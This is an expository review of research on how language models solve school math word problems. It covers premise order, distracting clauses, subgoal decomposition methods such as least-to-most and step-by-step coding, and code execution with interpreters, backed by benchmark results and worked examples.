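The worked example about James keeps the premises in the order of the text. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that changing this order could substantially reduce the accuracy of models of the time. They took 220 GSM8K problems of at least five sentences, left the last sentence in place and rearranged the others without changing the answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell from 67.3% to 51.8%, and GPT-4-Turbo's from 94.1% to 85.0%.

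In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, loses 10 bills on the way home, spends half of the rest, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills, which leaves him with 240 bills. All four models tested got the problem wrong when the text mentioned the lost bills last. The paper shows one wrong answer, 290, which the model reached by subtracting the 10 bills after the final exchange instead of at the start. Mistakes about the order of events were the most common type the researchers identified. The drops in accuracy probably overstate the effect of an arbitrary reordering, since the researchers searched for orderings that made a model fail and used those where they could.

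In a companion test with chains of logical rules, every model did best when the rules came in the order the proof used them, and irrelevant rules increased the effect of order. An extraction prompt could therefore have the model list events in the order they happened. This would probably help with Thomas's problem, but the model would have to notice "while getting home" when it wrote the list, and that is the clue the models missed.

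Later studies have found that the effects of order differ between models. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) tested reasoning about statements by witnesses and others. Shuffling the arguments raised GPT-4o's score and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by about twice as much. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested inferences from generalisations that allow exceptions. Putting the specific premise first took one model, Code Llama 13B, from 0% to about 80% on one kind of inference, but made GPT-4 Turbo worse. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reversing the premises reduced fallacies in most of the models it tested. These studies used logic tasks, and their results don't support any single order for a premise list.

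In the newest study, *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) gave 16 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters small chains of function values, such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, in 50 orders that all led to the same answer. The models that solved more problems had internal states that distinguished the orders more sharply. The rank correlation was 0.86 in one setting and 0.62 in the setting with the longest chains, where it was no longer statistically significant after allowing for model size. The evidence is correlational, but it gives no reason to think that a model must erase the original order to reason well.

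### Where an irrelevant clause does its damage

A distractor could mislead a model while it reads the facts, decides what to do with them, or does the arithmetic. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, tried to locate the failure inside Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The model represents each token as a long vector of numbers, which its 80 layers read and update in turn. Components called attention heads move information from one token's vector to another's.

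Qu and Gomes divide the solving of a problem into four stages, which they illustrate with Janet's ducks:

1. In schema abstraction, the model drops the ducks and muffins and keeps the structure: an amount produced, two amounts used, and a price for each one left.
2. In operation planning, it settles on the operations, (x − y − z) × u.
3. In operand binding, it puts in the numbers, (16 − 3 − 4) × 2.
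4. In computation, it works out 18.

This refines an earlier account from *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025), which found that models answering without written steps work in two stages, abstraction and then computation.

Evidence for most of the stages came from probes, simple classifiers that detect a given kind of information in the vectors. At the point where the model is about to answer, the probes could detect names from the story with an accuracy of 0.78 in early layers, but only 0.53, roughly chance, at layer 22. The numbers from the problem became detectable at layer 40, and the final answer between layers 40 and 80.

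The probes couldn't identify a plan, because one calculation can have many equivalent formulas. Qu and Gomes instead swapped vectors between two runs. They paired problems that differed by one operation, and replaced the vectors for the longer problem's text with those for the shorter one's. When they did this before layer 22, the model behaved as if it had been given the shorter problem. At layer 36, the swap had only 21% of its full effect, so the model had evidently extracted what it needed from the text by then. Qu and Gomes conclude that it forms the plan between these layers.

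They then added irrelevant clauses of the kind used in GSM-Symbolic, a templated version of GSM8K. The model's chain-of-thought accuracy fell from 95.0% to 78.0%. It fell only to 91.2% with a clause that required a real extra operation, and to 89.8% with harmless filler containing the same numbers as the irrelevant clauses. The numbers alone therefore explain less than half of the loss.

Next, they took problems that the model solved with the filler but failed with the distractor, and swapped the filler version's vectors into the failing run. Up to layer 22, this fully repaired the failure, but by layer 36 the effect had fallen to 10%. The damage happens in the same layers as the planning, before the model binds the numbers at layer 40.

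This timing doesn't prove that the plan is what goes wrong. Better evidence comes from switching off 297 attention heads in those layers, which the researchers chose because they reacted to the distracting clause. Accuracy on ordinary problems that the model had previously solved fell to 2%, compared with 98% when the researchers switched off the same number of random heads from other layers. Two annotators, who didn't know which heads were off, read 60 failures from each condition. They agreed that 91% of the failures with the chosen heads off had wrong or missing operations despite a correct reading of the problem, compared with 10% with random heads off. One problem asks how long a fog bank needs to cover a city 42 miles across if it spreads 3 miles in 398 minutes. The model answered 5,570 minutes instead of 5,572 with random heads off, and 398 with the chosen heads off.

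Of the 297 heads, 134 worked against starting a sentence about the distractor. Doubling their output corrected 51% of the problems that the model had failed because of an irrelevant clause. Doubling a similar number of random heads corrected 19%, so about 32 points of the gain are specific to these heads. Doubling the other 163 heads, which worked in favour of the distractor, corrected 33%, and Qu and Gomes warn against treating either group as the sole cause. They tested the doubling only on failures, so the number of right answers it would spoil is unknown. It worked less well in other models, correcting at best 37% in Gemma-2-9B, against 22% for random heads, and 26% in Qwen-2.5-14B, against 21%, a difference within the margin of error.

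If this account is right, listing the premises does not by itself correct the model's choice of operation. This is an inference, since Qu and Gomes did not test premise lists and GPT-3.5-Turbo may work differently internally. In the version of Janet's problem with the parrot, a perfect list would include the parrot's eggs and the neighbour's, and the model would still have to decide what to do with them. COMP's results are consistent with this, as it solved 75 of the 120 distractor problems and chain-of-thought prompting solved 76.

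Leaving those four eggs off the list would make the model less likely to use them. But to leave them out safely, the model has to recognize that they cancel, which requires a rough plan of the solution. Filtering the premises therefore moves the decision about which operations to use into the extraction call, the only call whose output COMP never reviews.

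## Choosing the next subgoal

After listing the premises, the model must choose which quantity to compute first. In COMP, it chooses again after every step, with all the earlier results in view. In other methods, it lists the subgoals before answering any of them, plans them at the start of a single response, or chooses them in a separate prompt used only to assign work. Correct arithmetic can't make up for a wrong subgoal, so the timing of this choice could matter a good deal.

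### Listing every subquestion first

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2023) introduced least-to-most prompting, a two-stage method named after a teaching technique in which a student gets a progressive series of prompts. In the decomposition stage, the prompt contains worked examples of splitting a problem, then the new problem, and the model replies with a list of subquestions. In the solving stage, the program sends the subquestions one at a time, each with all the earlier subquestions and their answers, and sends the original question last.

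In one worked example, the question is how old Kody is now. Mohamed is now twice 30 years old, and four years ago Kody was half as old as Mohamed. The subquestions are how old Mohamed is now (60), how old he was four years ago (56) and how old Kody was then (28). The original question then needs only one addition, 28 + 4 = 32.

Least-to-most prompting targets problems that need more steps than the worked examples in the prompt. It did best on tasks that are trivial to decompose, such as joining the last letters of the words in a list. The examples used lists of two and three words. On lists of 12 words, the GPT-3 model code-davinci-002 was right 74.0% of the time with least-to-most prompting and 31.8% with chain-of-thought prompting.

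The gain was much smaller on GSM8K. There, Zhou and colleagues merged the two stages into one response and gave the model a single worked example, a two-step problem about Elsa's and Anna's apples. For the chain-of-thought prompt, they deleted the list of subquestions from the same example.

| Steps in the expected solution | Least-to-most | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.53% | 76.68% |
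| 3 | 68.91% | 67.29% |
| 4 | 59.73% | 59.39% |
| 5 or more | 45.23% | 39.07% |
| All problems | 62.39% | 60.87% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the longest problems, which fits the method's purpose. The gain disappeared when the researchers improved the prompts for both methods, using several GSM8K problems as examples and separate stages for least-to-most. Chain-of-thought then scored 68.61% and least-to-most 68.01%. Most test questions were now the same length as the examples or shorter, so least-to-most could add little.

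Zhou and colleagues also found that the model could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had failed if they gave it a decomposition written by hand. The failures therefore seem to come from planning, although, as they acknowledge, finding the right decomposition essentially solves the problem, so the hand-written one gives away much of the answer. The result is compatible with the finding by Sprague and colleagues that chain-of-thought helps mainly with execution, because if writing out the steps mostly fixes the arithmetic, the remaining mistakes will tend to be in planning.

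### A plan inside the response

*Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (2023) uses no worked examples. It instructs the model to devise a plan that divides the task into subtasks and then carry out the plan, all in one response. The model therefore chooses its subgoals before it calculates anything, as in least-to-most prompting, but it can still depart from the plan later in the response.

A count of errors on GSM8K motivated the method. Of 46 wrong answers that a model gave after "Let's think step by step", 27 came from misunderstanding the problem, 12 from a missing step and 7 from a calculation error. A plan mainly addresses missing steps. Even if it fixed all 12, about three-quarters of the wrong answers would remain, mostly misunderstandings. A model that misreads a problem will probably plan for the wrong problem. Misunderstandings were also the most common error in the LaMDA chains of thought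 that Wei and colleagues read.

Across ten datasets covering three kinds of reasoning, PS+, a version of plan-and-solve prompting with more detailed instructions, beat earlier prompts that used no worked examples. On several arithmetic datasets, it also did about as well as chain-of-thought prompting with handwritten examples, which was useful in 2023 because it saved people the work of writing them. These results are weaker evidence that planning itself helps, because PS+ changed the instructions in other ways too.

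### Handing subtasks to specialised prompts

Li and colleagues took COMP's repeated decomposition from *Decomposed Prompting* (2022), which starts from the observation that a few examples of a complex task may not teach a model every step in it. One prompt, the decomposer, shows only the procedure, as a sequence of subtasks. Other prompts, the subtask handlers, each do one kind of subtask and have their own worked examples. The survey *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2023) calls the decomposer's output a "prompting program". As with software, a user can test a handler by itself, replace it with a better one or reuse it for another task, and a handler can split its own subtask further.

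Each handler has its own prompt, which has room for more examples than a prompt that must demonstrate the whole task. In the original experiments, this approach outperformed chain-of-thought prompting on questions about long texts.

School arithmetic involves fewer distinct skills than answering questions about a long text, which may require finding a passage, extracting a fact and combining it with another. In a GSM8K problem, nearly every step consists of reading a relation between quantities and doing one operation. The obvious candidate for a specialised handler is the calculation, which a program can do exactly. COMP keeps the repeated decomposition but not the specialised handlers, so it uses the same general prompt for every subgoal after the first.

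### Adam's apples in reverse

A comparison in Li and colleagues' paper shows how these differences can affect a solution. In the seed question, a large apple gives five slices and a small one gives three. Adam slices three large and five small apples and eats 15 slices, and the question is how many are left. The answer is 15 + 15 − 15 = 15, and GPT-3.5-Turbo found it with every method.

The perturbed problem is a "reversing operation" problem, in which the old answer becomes a given fact and one of the old facts becomes the question. Adam now slices three large apples and some small ones, eats 15 slices and has 15 left, and the question is how many small apples he had. He started with 30 slices, 15 of them from large apples, so the other 15 came from five small ones.

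With least-to-most prompting, the model wrote four subquestions:

1. How many slices were there before Adam ate any? It answered 30.
2. How many were there afterwards? It answered 15.
3. How many did he eat? It answered 15.
4. How many small apples did he slice? It answered 0.

The answer to the first subquestion is correct and needed for the solution. The next two ask for facts that the problem already states. The last requires finding the slices from the large apples, subtracting them from 30 and dividing by three, all at once. The model found the 15 slices from the large apples but subtracted them from the 15 slices left over and got 0. A subquestion about the slices from the small apples would have separated these operations, but the list had none, and the method doesn't allow adding one after seeing the first answers.

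COMP took four steps:

| Step | Subgoal | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slices from the large apples | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| 2 | Slices from the small apples | x × 3 = 3x |
| 3 | Slices before Adam ate any | 15 + 3x = 30 |
| 4 | The value of x | 3x = 15, so x = 5 |

No prompt had told the model to use algebra. Its first two subgoals are the same as in its solution to the seed question, where five small apples gave 15 slices. This time the number of small apples was missing, so the model called it x and kept going in the same order. It could have worked backwards without algebra (15 + 15 = 30, 30 − 15 = 15, 15 ÷ 3 = 5), but using x let it reuse a familiar plan. The third step also uses 30 without showing the addition that produces it.

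Choosing subgoals one at a time does not seem to explain the success, because the chain-of-thought solution did the same and still failed. It first found the 15 slices from the large apples, then gave the slices from the small apples as the next thing to find. It calculated these as 15 − 15 = 0, the same mistake as in the least-to-most solution. The solution even included the point that the number had to be greater than zero, because Adam had sliced some small apples, but it ended with the conclusion that he had sliced none.

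The COMP and chain-of-thought solutions had the same first two subgoals and differed in how the model calculated the second. COMP's review call may have replaced a bad draft of that step, or the draft may already have been right. Over all 120 reversed problems, COMP solved 77 and each of the other two methods solved 76, which is no evidence of a general advantage in working backwards.

### How much one subgoal should cover

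A subgoal that needs three operations, like the last one on the least-to-most list, can lead the model to skip or confuse one of them. A subgoal that only restates a fact wastes a call. The right size is somewhere in between, and the prompts of Zhou and colleagues are inconsistent about it. In one of their examples, Sandy buys four kinds of drinks and pays with a $20 bill. The decomposition prompt splits the cost of the drinks into five subquestions, one for each kind and one for the total. The solving prompt asks for the total in a single subquestion and does all the multiplications and the sum in one answer. The model was therefore given one size of subgoal while planning and another while solving. This mismatch may have made the method less effective, though the researchers did not test it.

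For school problems, a reasonable default is for each subgoal to require one operation on numbers already in the record. This makes errors easy to locate and matches COMP's instruction to do one calculation at a time. The rule has a limit, though. In the reversed apple problem, the second subgoal had no numerical value until the equation in the fourth step supplied one. A rule that allowed only numbers would have forced the model to work backward.

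A subgoal's unit matters as much as the number of operations. When Anne's friends each got 1.2 packs of sweets, chain-of-thought prompting led the model to round down to one pack. GPT-4 made a similar mistake in another reversed problem from Li and colleagues. Carla has 11 cups of flour, needs two for a dozen cookies and bakes 36 cookies today. GPT-4 correctly calculated that the five cups left for tomorrow make 2.5 dozen, but it treated half a dozen as impossible, rounded down and answered 24 instead of 30. The question asked for cookies, and if the subgoal had been the number of cookies that five cups make, the calculation would have been 5 × 6 = 30, with no fraction to round.

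### Signs of a bad subgoal

A repeated subgoal is the easiest mistake to notice. When COMP solved the seed question about Anne's sweets, the model found in the third step that each friend received 78 pieces. The fourth step repeated the subgoal in nearly the same words and gave 78 again as the final answer. The completion check had presumably returned "No" after the third step, when it should have stopped the loop. The repetition added one pass but didn't change the answer. A program can catch such repetitions by comparing each new subgoal with the earlier ones.

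Unused results are harder to interpret. The model computed Anne's 900 pieces, didn't use the result, and still answered correctly. The least-to-most solution didn't use its 30 slices either, and this caused the error. To detect either case, a program needs to know which earlier results each step uses, and COMP's steps don't include that information.

A faulty subgoal is hardest to notice when it answers a different question. The subquestion about what Maria spends on soap every 10 months could be computed correctly, but the original question asked about a year, and reviewing the arithmetic would not reveal the mismatch. A better test is to compare the person, unit and period in the subgoal with those in the question. This works best near the end of a solution, because early subgoals often rightly concern other people and units.

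### When a decomposition counts as valid

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify-RL*, turned similar ideas into tests that a computer can run. Their subject was symbolic differentiation, which means finding a formula for how fast an expression changes, and their aim was to build training exercises that run from easy to hard. They counted a subproblem as valid if it met three conditions:

- It is easier, with fewer functions nested inside one another than in the original. For sums, equal difficulty is acceptable.
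- It is helpful, so that its solution appears as a factor or a term in the solution to the original.
- It is related, meaning that it follows from the original by the chain, product or sum rule of calculus.

For the derivative of sin(x²), the chain rule gives x² as a subproblem, and the derivative of x² is 2x. The derivative of the whole expression is cos(x²) · 2x, which contains 2x, so the subproblem passes all three tests.

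Of the subproblems that a language model proposed, 94.2% passed the test for easiness, 88.7% passed the test for helpfulness and 91.3% passed the test for relatedness, but only 78.4% passed all three. They failed the helpfulness test most often, which fits the unused results in the word problems. Subproblems derived directly from the calculus rules always passed.

Qasim and colleagues then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the rule-based exercises, and its accuracy rose from 57.0% to 79.6%. Accuracy reached only 62.4% when subproblems did not have to be easier, and 69.2% when they did not have to help. All of these results come from 100 test problems. The researchers also estimate that the invalid fifth of the model-written subproblems would lower accuracy by about 4.8 points. They extrapolated this figure by taking 21.6% of the total 22.6-point gain, without a training run to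 test it.

The 78.4% is weak evidence of how often a model chooses a good subgoal in a word problem, because proposing practice exercises differs from deciding what to calculate next, and word problems have no short list of rules from which every valid step must follow. The test of helpfulness also requires the solution to the original problem. Algebra software can supply that for a derivative, but during a COMP run the model is still looking for the solution. The test could still be used afterwards to separate good solutions from wasteful ones.

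### Two questions in a chain

Decomposition should matter more as problems get longer. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) made longer problems by linking pairs of GSM8K questions so that the answer to the first becomes X in the second. In one pair, the first question is how many female Scottish unicorns there are if the world has 27 unicorns, a third of them are in the Scottish Highlands, and two-thirds of the Scottish ones are female. The second is how big Timothy's locker is if Peter's is X cubic inches, Peter's is a quarter of the size of Zack's, and Zack's is half the size of Timothy's. X is 6, so Zack's locker is 24 cubic inches and Timothy's is 48.

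The benchmark, Compositional GSM, has 1,200 such pairs. For each one, the researchers replaced a number in the second question with X and ran a code version of its solution to get the new answer. They then collected 16 solutions to each modified question from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. If fewer than four matched the computed answer, they checked the question by hand and changed the question if it made no sense.

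Even a reliable model should do worse on pairs, because it has two chances to fail. If it solves a fraction S₁ of the first questions and S₂ of the modified second ones, it should solve about S₁ × S₂ of the pairs. At 90% on each, that would be 81%. Hosseini and colleagues define the reasoning gap as the difference between the actual score on the pairs and this product. These are the gaps for the larger and smaller models of four families, in points below the expected score:

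| Family | Larger model | Gap | Smaller model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4o | 1.1 | GPT-4o mini | 14.2 |
| Gemini | 1.5 Pro | 5.8 | 1.5 Flash | 11.3 |
| Llama 3 | 70B | 4.9 | 8B | 27.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 27B | 18.0 | 9B | 37.3 |

The smaller models often did nearly as well as the larger ones on ordinary GSM8K questions, so their weakness showed only on the pairs. Training on mathematics didn't remove this weakness. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves more than 80% of difficult competition problems but fewer than 60% of these chained school problems.

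Memorised test questions don't seem to explain the gap, because most models did about as well on the modified second questions as on the originals. Hosseini and colleagues found two other causes. Some models failed the first question more often when the second appeared below it, for example by overlooking the word "each". Models also failed second questions that they could solve separately, even after getting the first one right. In a check on four Llama and Gemma models, this happened mainly when the second question depended on the answer to the first, and an unrelated first question did little harm.

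The Compositional GSM prompt gives the model its two main subgoals in order: solve the first question, then use its answer, X, in the second. Since the model doesn't have to find this split itself, the gap arises while it follows the plan, either from the smaller decisions within each question or from carrying X into the second. This limits how much a better list of subquestions could help.

Separate calls could remove the distraction, but only if each contained just the question it needs. A handler in *Decomposed Prompting* could work that way. COMP sends the full problem every time, so the model would still see the second question while working on the first. Hosseini and colleagues point out that methods with specialised handlers often require someone to know in advance which skills a task involves, or to write special prompts for it. Here the split would be easy to program because the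 questions are labelled, unlike those in ordinary word problems.

### Deeper and wider solutions

*MathGAP* (Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues, 2025) varied the structure of the solution more systematically. It represents a solution as a tree, with the stated facts at its leaves and the answer at its root. Every other point in the tree is an intermediate result that follows from the points below it. The depth of the tree is the largest number of steps between a fact and the answer, and its width is the number of facts. A program generates each tree before turning it into sentences, so every correct subgoal is known in advance, whereas subgoals can't be extracted automatically from an ordinary problem.

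Opedal and colleagues' opening example has depth 2 and width 5. Isabella has 17 apples and Lucy has 10 more, so Lucy has 27. John has 11 and Emily has 19, a difference of 8. Lucy has that many more apples than Sam, so Sam has 27 − 8 = 19. They call this solution nonlinear because its last step combines two intermediate results. In a linear solution, each step uses at most one intermediate result, so the model can use each result as soon as it has it.

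The researchers made 400 problems for each setting and tested models including GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3. On linear problems, accuracy generally fell as depth rose from 6 to 10, usually moderately, though Llama 3 70B stayed almost perfect. Wide problems were mostly harder than deep ones, even though they needed only one long sum. On nonlinear problems, every model's accuracy fell towards zero as depth rose from 3 to 6. Some mistakes occurred when a model needed a result it had found much earlier. COMP's running record of steps might help, but the researchers did not test such a method.

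Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't help consistently, even when the examples were as complex as the test problem. A mixture of simple and moderately complex examples usually did better than one-step examples alone. This casts some doubt on the idea behind least-to-most prompting that a model can learn from short examples how to break down long problems.

Reasoning models did much better when they were allowed enough output tokens. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 0.25% of nonlinear problems of depth 7 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and 76.5% with a limit of 10,000. Most of its failures at the lower limit came from running out of tokens rather than from poor planning. DeepSeek-R1 also improved with the higher limit, reaching 77.5% at depth 6.

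Opedal and colleagues then took 100 problems of depth 7, shuffled the sentences before the question, and raised the limit to 25,000 tokens. Shuffling didn't change the correct answers, but o1-preview solved only 5% of the problems and DeepSeek-R1 11%. In the original order, related facts are close together, so a model can find its next subgoal by reading on. After shuffling, it has to search for those facts. The difference suggests that the models struggled to choose the next subgoal, although some responses may still have run out of tokens. Both are early reasoning models, so their scores don't reliably indicate how 2026 models would perform.

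By the researchers' formula for the width, a problem of depth 7 contains 170 statements, and its tree has 127 intermediate results and answers to derive. COMP could spread that work over 382 calls, with one derivation per pass through the loop. But each time it chose a subgoal, the model would still have to find a usable set of facts among the 170 statements, in whatever order the premises were listed.

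## Computing the subgoal

In COMP, the model computes each subgoal by drafting the calculation itself and then reviewing the draft. Alternatively, the model can write code, either for the whole problem at once or for one subgoal at a time, and have a Python interpreter run it.

### Nine eggs, three ways

The first subgoal in Janet's problem is to find the number of eggs left to sell. When the model computes this in words, it writes "16 − 3 − 4 = 9". The 9 is a predicted token like any other, so it isn't guaranteed to be right.

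In a program for the whole problem, the subgoal is one line among several:

```
laid = 16
eaten = 3
baked = 4
left_to_sell = laid - eaten - baked
price = 2
answer = left_to_sell * price
```

The model writes all six lines before any of them runs, so the 9 is never part of its input. The model only has to name the right quantities and combine them correctly.

With code for one step at a time, the model writes the first piece and stops. The interpreter runs it, and the output goes back into the prompt before the model writes the next piece:

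```
# Step 1: eggs left to sell
left_to_sell = 16 - 3 - 4
print(left_to_sell)
>>> 9

# Step 2: dollars per day
left_to_sell = 9
print(left_to_sell * 2)
>>> 18
```

Here the model chooses its second subgoal after seeing the first result, as in COMP. Janet's problem takes three calls, two for the steps and one for the final answer, compared with seven in COMP.

All three versions follow the same plan, (16 − 3 − 4) × 2, but differ in how they execute it. Sprague and colleagues found that chain-of-thought helps most with execution. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* tests planning and execution separately. In some tasks, the model writes the expression without evaluating it, and in another it receives the expression and only has to calculate.

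### What the interpreter contributes

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) prompted a model with word problems solved by short programs. They left the final answers out of these examples because an interpreter would run the model's program to get the answer. Their main model, code-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained on code as well as text, solved 72.0% of GSM8K with programs and 65.6% with chain-of-thought prompting.

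Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) published almost the same method in the same month, in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, and got 71.6% against 63.1% with the same model. They describe their worked examples as coming from the training set, but one of them, Janet's problem, is a GSM8K test question. This hardly affects the score, because the test set has about 1,300 questions.

Gao and colleagues then removed the interpreter. The model wrote the same kind of program but had to state the output itself, and accuracy fell to 23.2%, close to the 19.7% it scored with no reasoning at all. This is probably because a program contains no intermediate results. It has the name `left_to_sell` where a chain of thought would have the value 9, so the model must do every operation at once when it reaches the answer.

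In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on 40 algorithmic tasks. Executing the code beat reasoning in words by 31.6 points, but having the model simulate its own code beat it by only 0.15 points.

The interpreter is only part of the explanation, though. When Gao and colleagues had the model compress each solution into a single expression, such as `return 5 + 2 + 2`, accuracy was only 47.8%, even though the interpreter did the arithmetic. Replacing meaningful variable names with single letters gave 59.0%, below the 63.1% that chain-of-thought scored in the same comparison. Adding comments to explain the letters raised accuracy to 69.0%. Chen and colleagues found similar results, with 45.8% for a single equation and 60.2% for programs using a, b and c. Programs seem to work best when each line names a subgoal, so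 exact arithmetic does not replace stating subgoals.

Chen and colleagues also tried leaving the chain of thought in words and correcting its equations with a calculator. This raised accuracy on GSM8K only from 63.1% to 65.4%. They blame the rigid way they applied the calculator to the finished text. There may also have been little to correct, since pure arithmetic slips made up only 8% of the wrong chains that Wei and colleagues read.

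### Seven-digit numbers

Half of the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8. To test larger numbers, Gao and colleagues made GSM-Hard by replacing one number in each question with a random one of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell from 65.6% to 23.1% with chain-of-thought and from 72.0% to 61.2% with programs.

In one question, a bumper car rink has 12 red cars, two fewer green cars than red, three times as many blue cars as green, and some yellow ones, with 75 cars in total. The model correctly found 23 yellow cars. The GSM-Hard version changes the number of red cars to 9,318,738 but keeps the total at 75. The model followed the same steps but got −55,828,829 instead of −46,593,607.

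Gao and colleagues compared 25 pairs of chains like this and found nearly identical reasoning in 16. They conclude that large numbers mainly cause arithmetic errors. In at least one of the other nine pairs, the reasoning was also wrong. In the original problem, the model correctly calculated a discount of $2 on each of three baskets as $6. When the question included a large price elsewhere, the model calculated the discount as 18 × 2, multiplying by the price of a basket instead of the number of baskets.

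The benchmark may slightly favour programs. For the 71% of questions that PAL had solved, the researchers put the new number into PAL's program and took its output as the correct answer. If a program had originally reached the right answer by luck, its new output could be wrong and still count as correct. The researchers checked 25 programs by hand and found no such case.

### How much of the gain is execution

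Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution by having models write a plan as a Python program and then finish the problem in different ways. They used GSM8K, GSM-Hard and two sets of logic problems, ContextHub and FOLIO. These are the arithmetic results for two of the models, as percentages of problems solved:

| Method | GSM8K, Llama 3.1 70B | GSM8K, GPT-4o mini | GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 70B | GSM-Hard, GPT-4o mini |
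|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 39.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 12.3 |
| Plan, then direct answer | 42.2 | 39.3 | 15.8 | 17.4 |
| Plan, then working in words | 94.7 | 92.0 | 49.7 | 51.5 |
| Chain-of-thought | 96.1 | 94.2 | 47.8 | 52.2 |
| Plan, then interpreter | 94.4 | 90.5 | 68.0 | 70.4 |

The researchers attribute "much of" the benefit of chain-of-thought to execution without giving a percentage, but the table allows an estimate. On GSM8K with Llama 3.1 70B, chain-of-thought gained 57.0 points over direct answers, and a plan alone gained 3.1, or about 5% of the benefit. The plan's share was about 11% with GPT-4o mini, and a plan alone slightly lowered accuracy with two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Execution therefore accounts for roughly 90% or more of the benefit on GSM8K. On GSM-Hard, the same subtraction puts execution's share at 87% to 99%, depending on the model.

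This estimate attributes to execution any benefit that a written plan does not provide. That includes any benefit a model reasoning in words gets from revising its plan as results come in.

The interpreter's advantage depends on the numbers in the problem. On GSM-Hard it beat chain-of-thought by about 20 points. On GSM8K it helped only Mistral 7B, the weakest of the four models, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.3% with it and 86.4% without it. The models planned slightly worse in Python than in words, and most errors came from programs that ran but computed the wrong thing. With GPT-4o mini, 9.5% of the answers were wrong but only 1.5% of the programs failed to run.

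Even with the interpreter, Llama 3.1 70B dropped from 94.4% on GSM8K to 68.0% on GSM-Hard. The problems have the same structure and the interpreter does the arithmetic exactly, so calculation errors can't explain the 26-point loss. The absurd numbers may lead models to rewrite the problem, as when Struppek and colleagues' model treated Janet's 4,933,828 eggs as a typo. Errors in the answer key could also contribute.

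### A planning loop without a calculator

COMP has the model do the arithmetic itself. Plain chain-of-thought already has the model write out the computation, which accounts for most of the gain. On school problems with small numbers, COMP can therefore improve on chain-of-thought mainly by fixing mistakes in reading and planning, and its extra calls do go to those steps.

In the test by Sprague and colleagues that is closest to COMP, the model follows a plan by working in words. This did worse than chain-of-thought on GSM8K with all four models, by 1.4 points with Llama 3.1 70B and by 11.2 with Mistral 7B. The comparison is imperfect because the model wrote the whole plan in Python beforehand, whereas COMP sets its subgoals in words, one at a time. Still, the result gives little reason to expect an explicit plan to help when the same model writes the plan and does the arithmetic.

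A calculator should be the most useful available fix for a loop like COMP when the numbers are long or awkward, as they can be in the GSM-Plus problems with changed numbers. Adding one would be a small change. After each subgoal, the program could prompt the model for a line of code, run it and add the result to the record.

### Code one step at a time

*SBSC* (Singh, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) uses a loop of this kind, called Step-by-Step Coding. In each turn the model names a subtask and writes a program for it, and the next turn begins with that program's output. The loop ends when the model writes a fixed stop phrase or, as a safeguard, after 15 turns, whereas COMP has no turn limit.

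Step-by-step coding was designed for competition mathematics, where a solution may depend on something the model discovers halfway through. On 330 problems from the AIME, an invitational exam for strong American school students, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 9.1% with chain-of-thought, 27.5% with one program per problem and 35.5% with step-by-step code. The step-by-step method took 6.9 turns per problem on average, so the researchers also compared it with a majority vote over seven samples of each other method. Voting over seven whole-problem programs reached 28.8%. This comparison comes closer to equal computation than most, though the model also has to reread the earlier turns at each step. Voting did better in one case, when GPT-4o scored 48.7% on OlympiadBench with step-by-step code and 49.6% with a vote over seven attempts by a method that mixes reasoning in words with a single program.

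Part of the advantage comes from repairing errors locally. The prompt instructs the model to correct the current step if its code fails and adds, "DO NOT restart solving from Step 1." Without that line, Claude's score on three years of AIME problems dropped from 27 to 16. However, the interpreter reports only code that fails to run, so it doesn't catch a step that runs but computes the wrong quantity.

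Setting out all the subquestions first helped less. Gao and colleagues report that programs improved least-to-most prompting, but Singh and colleagues found that on competition problems the combination at best matched the other code-based methods. More recently, THINC-4B was trained to write one short plan in words and do everything else in code. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) reports that 99.2% of the model's final answers come from interpreter output.

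### The same methods on Claude Haiku 4.5

By 2026, models could do school arithmetic well enough that code might no longer help. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on 1,000 pairs of problems. Each pair had a GSM8K problem and a GSM-Symbolic version with different names and numbers. All three methods used the same eight worked problems in their prompts and a temperature of 0.

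| Method | Originals solved | Altered versions solved | Broke | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 97.9% | 96.6% | 18 | 5 |
| One program (PAL) | 97.2% | 95.5% | 31 | 14 |
| Step-by-step code | 96.4% | 95.0% | 25 | 11 |

A problem "broke" if the model solved the original but failed the altered version, and it was "fixed" if the reverse happened. Chain-of-thought did best on every measure except the number of problems fixed, and it had the fewest failures to fix. The differences in these counts were not statistically significant (p = .096). If the methods were equally robust, differences at least this large would arise about one time in ten. The test also assumes three independent groups of problems, but Kutakh used the same 1,000 problems for every method.

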